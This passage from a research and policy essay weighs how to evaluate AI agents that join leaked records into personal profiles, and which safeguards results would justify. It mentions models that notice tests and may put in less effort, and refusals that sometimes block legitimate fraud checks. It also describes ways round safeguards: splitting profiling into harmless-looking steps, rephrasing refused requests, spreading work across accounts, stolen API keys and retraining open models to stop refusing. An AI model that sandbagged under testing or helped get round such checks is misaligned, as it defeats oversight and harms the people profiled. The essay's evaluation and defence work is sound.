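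Models may also notice that the country is invented. Anthropic scores recorded test conversations from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that evidence from inside the model links its belief that it is being tested to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

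A model that recognises an aggregation test might refuse less often because no real people are at risk, or it might put in less effort. Researchers could tell the model in half of the runs that everyone in the records is invented, then compare the results. A large difference would show that this information affects the model's behaviour, but finding no difference would be harder to interpret because the model may have inferred that the people were invented in the other runs too.

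### Whether the test understates an agent's skill

A poor result may only mean that the researchers gave the agent poor instructions. OpenAI describes its own capability tests as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or different software around the model could improve the results. The risk of underestimating a model is considerable for profiling, because the software around the model made a large difference in Chen and colleagues' tests.

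The test should therefore include two versions of the agent. The first would be an ordinary product that participants use unmodified. The second would be a version that specialists spend several weeks improving in a practice country, with full access to the answers there. The improved version matters even for attackers of modest skill, because one capable person could build it and sell it to them.

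The specialists should record how the model's performance rises with their effort. If performance has levelled off after three weeks, the final score is probably near what the model can do. If it is still rising, the developer should treat the score as a minimum and leave a margin below the threshold.

The opposite danger is comparing an agent that specialists have improved for weeks with linkage software that someone set up in an afternoon. The teams working on the agent and the software should have similar budgets, and people who expect agents to make little difference should help choose the software.

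### Checking the results with volunteers

Researchers should compare simulated results with results from real people who have agreed to take part. About 100 volunteers could use their right under European law to request copies of the personal data that shops, clubs and former employers hold about them. The researchers could turn these records into small private "leaks" and mix them with the records of a million invented people. This would create a large pool without using strangers' data.

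The volunteers would check each profile and mark every fact as current, out of date or wrong. Without this check, researchers have to rely on their own judgement. For example, when Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from interview transcripts, their agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not fully verify them.

A sample of 100 volunteers can only reveal large discrepancies between a simulation's predictions and the real identification rate. If an agent identified 60 of them, the true rate could be from about 50% to 70%. That would cast doubt on a simulation that predicted 90%, but not on one that predicted 65%. Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical, since people who fear being found have good reason not to volunteer.

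A volunteer's consent does not cover the other people in their records. Old emails mention relatives and colleagues, so the researchers would need to replace those people's names and details before an agent read the emails. They should also exclude anyone hiding from an abuser, show each profile only to the person it describes, and delete everything if that person withdraws.

### Research on stolen data

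Testing agents on actual leaks would be more realistic, and some researchers would defend it. They might argue that criminals already have the data, so one more careful use adds little harm and could help protect the victims. Researchers have published useful work on leaked records, including the university password study and the analysis of the Turkish registry.

The case is weaker for aggregation because a successful experiment would produce a file more dangerous than any of the leaks that went into it. Researchers could not disguise the data first, as the registry study did, because a test of profiling has to join names, addresses and secrets. The people in the file would not have agreed to the research, and it would be hard to ask them without first identifying them.

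The Menlo Report (US Department of Homeland Security, 2012) sets out ethical principles for computer security research, including weighing benefits against harms and respecting the people affected. By that standard, a team that wants to use real leaked records would have to show that it could not answer its question with simulated records and volunteers. Simulated records and volunteers can answer most of the questions here, except how often real leaks contain the documents that would let an agent link otherwise separate records.

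An organisation that already holds leaked data in order to notify victims could count how many people appear in two or more leaks, how many of those people have records that share an identifier, and how many also appear in a letter or an email. It could then publish only the totals. Nobody would need to buy stolen data, copy it or build a profile.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Publishing the test could help criminals, because a detailed account of the best agent would save them the weeks the specialists spent improving it. Lermen and colleagues described their method only in general terms and did not release their agent, its prompts or its tool settings.

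The greater risk may come from the simulator and the scoring program together. The simulator can generate endless leaks and the scoring program can mark every profile automatically, so anyone with both could train a model to aggregate records by rewarding it for high scores. The researchers should therefore keep at least the scoring program private.

Those who run the evaluation can publish the definitions, the thresholds, the error rates in the invented data and the results for every arm without revealing much. Outsiders need these to judge whether the conclusion follows. A few independent evaluators should have access to the rest under an agreement, because without it no outsider could check whether the agent failed only because of a mistake in the setup. The simulated countries used for scoring should remain secret and change with each round, or their records may end up in the next model's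 training data.

If the researchers withhold the details, defenders learn less about which clues made people easy to find. The researchers could still tell them which kinds of field contributed most to correct links, without revealing how the agent searched. If a company learned that many of the links came from old delivery addresses, it could delete those addresses from its records.

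## Which mitigations the results could support

Most measures against aggregation also hinder people who have good reasons to link records. Fraud investigators check whether two customers are the same person, journalists work out who appears in a leaked file, and breach responders identify the people whose data was stolen so that they can warn them. An evaluation can show where agents make aggregation easier, and therefore which measures would help enough to justify hindering this work.

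### Telling a model not to link people

A company that builds a product on a language model can give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt. Ko and colleagues repeated their InferLink test with a system prompt that prohibited matching named records to anonymous ones through shared fields. The model was supposed to refuse requests to identify someone and offer statistics about groups instead. The usefulness score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well the agent completed its task.

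| Request | Model | Correct links, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13%, 0% | 0.87, 0.77 |
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77%, 7% | 0.97, 0.92 |
| Find anyone in both tables | GPT-5 | 85%, 0% | 0.85, 0.79 |
| Find anyone in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92%, 7% | 0.98, 0.82 |
| Find a particular person | GPT-5 | 85%, 2% | 0.87, 0.82 |
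| Find a particular person | Claude 4.5 | 98%, 3% | 0.99, 0.45 |

The instruction worked best for ordinary analysis, where it prevented most unrequested links and reduced Claude 4.5's usefulness by only 0.05. A company whose staff use agents on customer data could adopt the instruction if an evaluation found frequent unrequested linking. Each row covers only 60 cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 5% even where the result is 0%.

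When the request named a person, GPT-5 seems to have lost little usefulness and Claude 4.5 more than half. But these requests were worded as fraud checks. In one example, the user suspected a customer of posting anonymous reviews to boost a product's ratings and asked for that customer's record. GPT-5 made the link in only 2% of cases, so its usefulness score of 0.82 must mostly reflect other parts of the task. An investigator who needed the link would almost never have got it from either model.

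Criminals who build their own agents write their own system prompts and would leave this instruction out. A developer could train the same behaviour into the model, but then it would apply to every investigator too. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask a model to link a named person's records, and ten of them are criminals. A model that refused 97% of these requests would turn away nearly all of the criminals, but also about 960 people with legitimate reasons. The criminals could then switch to another model, but a bank's investigators may be allowed to use only one.

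### Why a similar instruction failed elsewhere

Chen and colleagues also wrote a system prompt telling models to refuse privacy-related tasks and tested it on 1,912 requests from four stages of their profiling agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Qwen Coder refused none of them. GPT-4o refused 6.88% of the requests at one stage and none at the others. The researchers counted badly formatted answers as refusals, so the 6.88% may be too high.

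The most likely explanation is that Ko and colleagues' requests stated their aim and Chen and colleagues' did not. A request to find a customer in an anonymous table, given a second table to compare it with, makes the aim clear. Chen and colleagues' software divided the work into steps, such as rating a source or extracting facts from a page, that look the same whether the task is profiling a stranger or reviewing literature. The two teams also used different models and instructions, so the difference in results may have other causes.

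Cases from real use fit this explanation. Anthropic reports that Claude refused Iranian security units' explicit requests for profiling but often helped them write surveillance software. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a report on people the police wanted to control, then produced similar guidance when the user rephrased the request.

Even a low refusal rate can interrupt a long task. If a model refuses 6.88% of steps at random and a profile takes ten steps, about half of the profiles will involve at least one refusal. But software can usually repeat or reword the refused step.

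In the hypothetical evaluation, safeguards removed nearly all of the agent's advantage over ordinary linkage software. That result would justify keeping the safeguards only if some participants had software that divided the task into steps. If everyone typed requests into a chat window, the test would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

### Monitoring whole sessions

If single steps look harmless, a developer can examine the whole session, because a long series of searches about one private individual shows more about the user's purpose than any single search.

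Most of the published evidence on such monitoring concerns hacking. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. The classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages in records of agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The classifier reduced the system's output speed by 0.6% in one test, so a developer could run it for all users.

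A false alarm rate of 5% is high when misuse is rare. If 100 sessions in a million involve misuse, the classifier could flag about 50,000 harmless sessions and at most 100 harmful ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. A developer could use the flags to select sessions for a closer check, but a flag alone would not justify a ban. The classifier might flag a journalist working on a leak, and a review by the developer's staff could expose confidential sources.

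An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor combining weak signals from many accounts caught hacking attempts distributed this way about 30% earlier than one that judged each session separately, though this advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can detect deanonymization, because the researchers' own method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which millions of people do for ordinary reasons. Hacking involves tools and targets that a monitor can recognise, whereas linking records may involve only a spreadsheet.

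Anthropic has disclosed bans on groups that were compiling files on dissidents and religious leaders. In at least one case, it connected accounts through shared infrastructure, so a monitor can use evidence other than the text of each request. Many of these users also made their purpose obvious, for instance by telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the Chinese state. The bans show that developers catch some careless users, but they don't show how many careful ones go unnoticed. Anthropic says its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in one group of cases, where Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

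Monitoring would be justified if a model crossed the threshold for targeted misuse and users could get around its refusals by dividing the task into steps. The developer should first test the monitor on sessions from the simulated country, mixed with sessions in which fraud investigators and breach responders do their normal work. A monitor that can't distinguish the two kinds of session would mainly burden the investigators.

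### Bulk limits and verified access

A developer could limit how many private individuals an account can research in a day. With a limit of 20, a fraudster who wanted 10,000 profiles within 30 days would need 17 accounts, which is inconvenient but manageable. The limit wouldn't affect a stalker looking for one person. It would also hinder legitimate work, since a breach responder with millions of files would reach it within minutes.

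Bulk limits therefore make sense only if an evaluation shows that agents make mass profiling profitable. The invented result did not show this. The danger there came from people who were each looking for one person, and a bulk limit would not have stopped them.

Lermen and colleagues also suggest limits for websites that hold personal data, such as restricting bulk exports and automated collection. These would not affect a leak an attacker has already downloaded, but they could make it harder to check old facts against newer sources, which is one way an agent could improve on the leaked data.

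Verified access would exempt approved users from such limits. A developer could confirm that an applicant works for a bank's fraud team or a breach response company before allowing linking that it refuses to others. It could also let people profile themselves after they prove their identity. Chen and colleagues' volunteers used their profiles to learn what was public about them, which a general ban on profiling would have prevented.

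The burden would fall mostly on people without institutional backing, such as freelance journalists and volunteers who help victims of stalking. Some reporters would also rather not tell an AI company what they are investigating.

Criminals can steal approved access. The French-speaking hacker who made leaked records searchable by name ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. The activity therefore appeared to come from the keys' owners. Anthropic also reports attempts to reach restricted models through the companies and evaluators that have permission to use them. Providers would need to combine verification at sign-up with monitoring for sudden changes in how an account is used.

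### The limit set by downloadable models

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model, which people can download, run on their own computers and retrain to stop refusing. Alfano and colleagues' monitor needs access to the model's internal activations, but whoever runs the model can leave the monitor out.

Banning an account can achieve little against a system that runs on local models. A consultant used Claude to design software for a surveillance system in Mali that writes intelligence files on phone users. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not stop it.

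Evaluators should therefore run the same test on the best downloadable model. If participants got correct, current profiles for 36% of the people in the leaks with the more capable model and 33% with the downloadable one, restricting the more capable model would lower the 36% by at most 3 percentage points. If they got only 20% with the downloadable model, the restriction could lower it by 16 points, until a better downloadable model appeared.

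That calculation assumes attackers can set up a downloadable model as easily as they can open an account for a hosted one. Many can't, so restrictions on hosted models may still stop impulsive or unskilled people. The test could measure this effect by having one group of human participants install the downloadable model themselves.

### Finding out which fields allow linkage

Reducing the data that organisations hold works against every kind of matcher, with or without an agent. Researchers can work out which fields to remove first by taking one field at a time out of the test records and measuring how many links disappear.

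When birth date, surname and town all agree in Dana Marrow's shop and clinic records, the probability that both records describe the same woman is above 0.999. The probability falls to 0.77 without the surname, 0.70 without the town and 0.12 without the birth date, so the birth date contributes most. The shop can break the link by itself by leaving out the birth date, because a field helps a matcher only if both records contain it.

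An organisation can sometimes make a field less precise instead of deleting it. If the shop kept only Dana's year of birth, a matching year would add about 6 points to the score instead of 14.6. The probability would be 0.90 if the towns also matched, and below 0.01 if neither record gave a town.

The same test with an agent would take the simulated leaks, remove a field from all of them and repeat the searches. In the invented evaluation, the agent alone identified 54% of the people in the leaks. Removing fields might then give results like these, which are also invented:

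| Removed from the leaks | People correctly identified | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | |
| Birth date | 33% | −21 points |
| Emails and letters | 41% | −13 points |
| Street address | 51% | −3 points |
| Postcode | 53% | −1 point |
| Street address and postcode | 37% | −17 points |

The street address and the postcode can replace each other, so removing one achieves little while the other remains, and testing only single fields would make addresses seem unimportant. Researchers should therefore also test removing pairs of fields that carry similar information. With 12 fields and 700 searches per test at $2 each, testing every field separately would cost $16,800, and testing all 66 pairs would cost $92,400. Researchers could save money by using ordinary linkage software to find the pairs that matter, then testing only those pairs with the agent.

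The researchers should use a model without safeguards, because refusals could distort the ranking. In Ko and colleagues' cases, GPT-5 found a named person 95% of the time when the shared fields described personal habits, but only 65% of the time when they described times and places. Refusals explain most of this gap, so it is weak evidence that times and places identify people less well. GPT-5 refused 25% of the requests about times and places, perhaps because they resembled tracking.

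### Shorter retention and separate email addresses

A field that allows many links is a good candidate for earlier deletion. European data protection law already requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, though many keep old records anyway. If a shop gains 100,000 customers a year and keeps each customer's details for ten years, a breach would expose about a million people. Deleting the details after two years would reduce that to about 200,000.

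Shorter retention doesn't protect records that have already leaked, so its benefits come slowly. It also removes evidence, such as old addresses and accounts, that fraud investigators use to recognise a returning offender. Tax law requires businesses to keep some records for years. A sensible compromise is for businesses to keep the transaction record but delete details they no longer need for it, such as the customer's birth date.

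People can make their own records harder to join by using a different email address for each site. Several email services create these addresses, called aliases, and forward the messages to one inbox. Using separate aliases prevents a simple database join on email address. An agent might still link the accounts through a name and a delivery address, but it would need more evidence and computation. An alias that only adds a word to the person's usual address gives little protection, since the usual address is still visible.

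Email aliases would be most useful if the evaluation showed that most successful links relied on a shared email address. The main inconvenience is that the owner has to keep track of the aliases, including when checking whether any have appeared in a breach.

Chen and colleagues suggest smaller changes for websites that publish personal information: removing hidden data from uploaded files and no longer linking a person's profiles automatically. Of the 49 PDFs their agent collected, 15 still named the author and the software in their hidden data, and 7 of 49 images kept details such as the camera model or, in some cases, the location. The researchers also helped volunteers send deletion requests based on the agent's findings, and publishers removed the original pages and later the copies. Text that people planted on their own pages to confuse an agent worked in at most 0.23% of trials.

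### Deletion by data brokers

California residents can now send a single request for all registered data brokers to delete their information. They do this through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which the state's privacy agency opened to them on 1 January 2026. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the system. A request covers more than 600 brokers, which have had to process requests since 1 August. They must also delete any data they later collect about the person.

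The platform is itself a record linkage system. It hashes each detail a resident enters, and brokers compare these hashes with hashes of their own data, so they don't receive the details themselves. Changing one letter changes the hash completely, so brokers must first put their data into a standard format. A misspelt name or an email address the broker doesn't have can still prevent a match. If the details fit several people, the broker may keep the record but can no longer sell or share it.

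An agent can consider partial matches and read free text, so it might link a person to records that the deletion system missed. Residents can improve the system's chances of finding their records by entering more identifiers, such as a vehicle identification number or a phone's advertising ID. Using separate email addresses makes this harder, because someone with 40 aliases would have to enter all of them to get the same result.

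The law doesn't require brokers to delete information that the government makes public, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*, so someone's home address may remain available through property records after every broker has complied. The platform also can't delete the copies of leaks that criminals already have. It can only reduce the current information available for updating those leaks and the amount of data that thieves could take from a broker in future.

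By 25 August, more than 500,000 Californians had registered to have data brokers delete their personal information, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). That is just over 1% of the state's population, but still a large change from the older system, in which people had to contact each company separately. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that about a quarter of some 570 registered brokers had disclosed receiving no deletion requests from Californians in their latest filings.

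Registrations don't show how much data brokers deleted. In October, CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) described brokers as processing requests. Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026) reported that the agency planned to review brokers' results from the first 90 days. The most useful figure would be the share of requests that brokers matched, because an unmatched request leaves the record in place.

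Evaluators could estimate the benefit of deleting data brokers' records by removing broker-style directories from the simulated web and repeating the test. If the agent then found far fewer current addresses, that would support deletion systems like California's. Banks and investigators who buy brokers' data to check identities would lose some of it, although California's law exempts certain records.

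### Action against sellers of leaks

Closing a service that sells searches of leaked data cuts off its customers, at least for a time. Other people can start a similar one with copies of the same data, as the seizures of two such services in 2020 and 2022 showed. Nobody appears to have measured how long customers take to find a replacement or how many give up.

Closing lookup services would be most worthwhile if the evaluation found that an exact join does almost as well as an agent. The main danger would then come from simple lookups, and restricting language models would achieve little. If agents do much better, closing the services would still deprive them of a convenient source of data, but it would not stop an attacker who had already downloaded the leaks.

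Governments should direct legal action at the sale and misuse of leaked data, because a law against merely possessing it could stop breach responders from identifying victims, journalists from reporting on leaks, and researchers from studying how criminals use old passwords.

### Making leaked facts less useful

Organisations can also stop treating facts that never change as proof of identity. A bank may use a birth date or a previous address to find a customer's record, but these details can't prove that the caller is that customer if they have been leaked.

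David Temoshok of NIST, the US standards agency, told the trade outlet PYMNTS that its guidelines did not allow personal-knowledge questions for identity checks, because breaches had made the answers "pretty much publicly available". *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) has since replaced the edition Temoshok was discussing, but years of further breaches have strengthened that reason. Guidance alone had not ended the practice. Temoshok said that government bodies and companies were still asking such questions, and the US Government Accountability Office had recently told six federal agencies to improve their online checks.

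Better checks might use an identity document or a code sent to an address the organisation has already confirmed. These exclude some people, including those without documents or a smartphone, so organisations need an alternative such as an in-person appointment. The case for replacing the questions does not depend on agents, because the theft of US taxpayers' records in 2015 showed that criminals could already answer them.

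Passkeys make old password leaks useless against accounts that accept only passkeys. A passkey is a secret key that stays on the user's device or in a password manager, while the website keeps only a matching public key. A thief who steals the public key can't log in with it, and the passkey won't work on an imitation of the site. However, many sites still accept a password as well, or let a caller recover an account by answering personal questions, and an attacker can use these weaker routes instead.

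Until people switch, websites can check their users' passwords against leaked ones and reset those that match. The university password study suggests that this would protect many people. The main drawbacks are locked accounts, calls to support staff, and fake reset messages from criminals who take advantage of the real ones.

Neither passkeys nor resets would stop a fraudster from using personal details to persuade someone to send money, or a stalker from finding an address. People at risk of such fraud or stalking need a warning. The most important leaks for them may be ones that have recently become linkable, such as a dissident group's membership list and a later leak that includes the members' home addresses.

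A notification service can use a simple query to find people who appear in both leaks under the same email address. To find those who used different addresses, it would have to link records itself, which would create the list an attacker wants. If its matches were 90% correct, one warning in ten would go to the wrong person and might reveal someone else's membership. The service should therefore search only for identifiers that appear in both leaks, leave the details out of the message and show them only after the recipient proves their identity.

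If the evaluation shows that agents often link records without a shared identifier, a broader warning would be safer. The service could tell everyone in the membership leak that their address may now be easy to find, without checking which of them it could locate. These warnings should be rare, or people will start to ignore them.

### Developers' safety frameworks and European law

Developers already prohibit much of this conduct. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, bans surveillance and profiling of people without their consent. Developers' safety frameworks, which commit them to precautions when a model becomes dangerously capable, mostly concern much larger disasters. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tool that helped stalkers find people would probably never cause harm on that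 scale, however serious the harm to each victim.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Aggregation is not on the list, but it could come under manipulation if someone used profiles to influence large numbers of people, since the definition of that risk includes personalised targeting.

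The code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which under EU law include the protection of personal data. But the AI Act counts a risk as systemic only if it has a significant effect on the EU market or involves harm that can spread at scale. A model that made mass profiling profitable might pose such a risk. A model that only helped determined individuals find particular people probably would not, although that was the danger in the invented evaluation.

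It would be proportionate for developers to commit to running the test before major releases, publishing the comparison with linkage software and stating in advance which result would lead to which safeguard. Regulators could ask for the same information without having to approve each model. Putting aggregation in the same category as biological weapons would be excessive on present evidence.

### From results to responses

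The table uses the proposed evaluation's threshold for targeted misuse, which is 10 extra profiles per 100 people in the leaks. Several rows can apply to the same model.

| Result | Response | Restrict the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A person with an agent does no better than a person with linkage software | Reduce stored data and stop accepting fixed facts as proof of identity | No |
| An exact join finds nearly everyone whom the agent finds | Encourage separate email addresses and act against sellers of leaks | No |
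| A few fields account for most links | Delete those fields earlier or store them less precisely | No |
| The agent often links people without being asked | Add a privacy instruction to workplace tools, with exceptions for investigators | Only in those tools |
| The agent often names the wrong person | Train it to decline weak matches and to list the records behind each answer | No, but correct the fault |
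| The model crosses the threshold for targeted misuse, and refusals remove the gain even when software divides the task | Keep the refusals and repeat the test after each major update | Yes, for requests to profile private individuals |
| The model crosses the threshold for targeted misuse, and dividing the task defeats the refusals | Monitor whole sessions and offer verified access to legitimate users | Yes, before release |
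| Each extra profile costs less than $2 | Add bulk limits, with exemptions for verified breach responders | Yes |
| A downloadable model does almost as well | Put most of the effort into stored data, identity checks and warnings | Only where the restriction costs legitimate users little |
| Phishing trials find no benefit from fuller profiles | Concentrate on passwords and identity checks | Not to prevent phishing, though stalking may still justify it |
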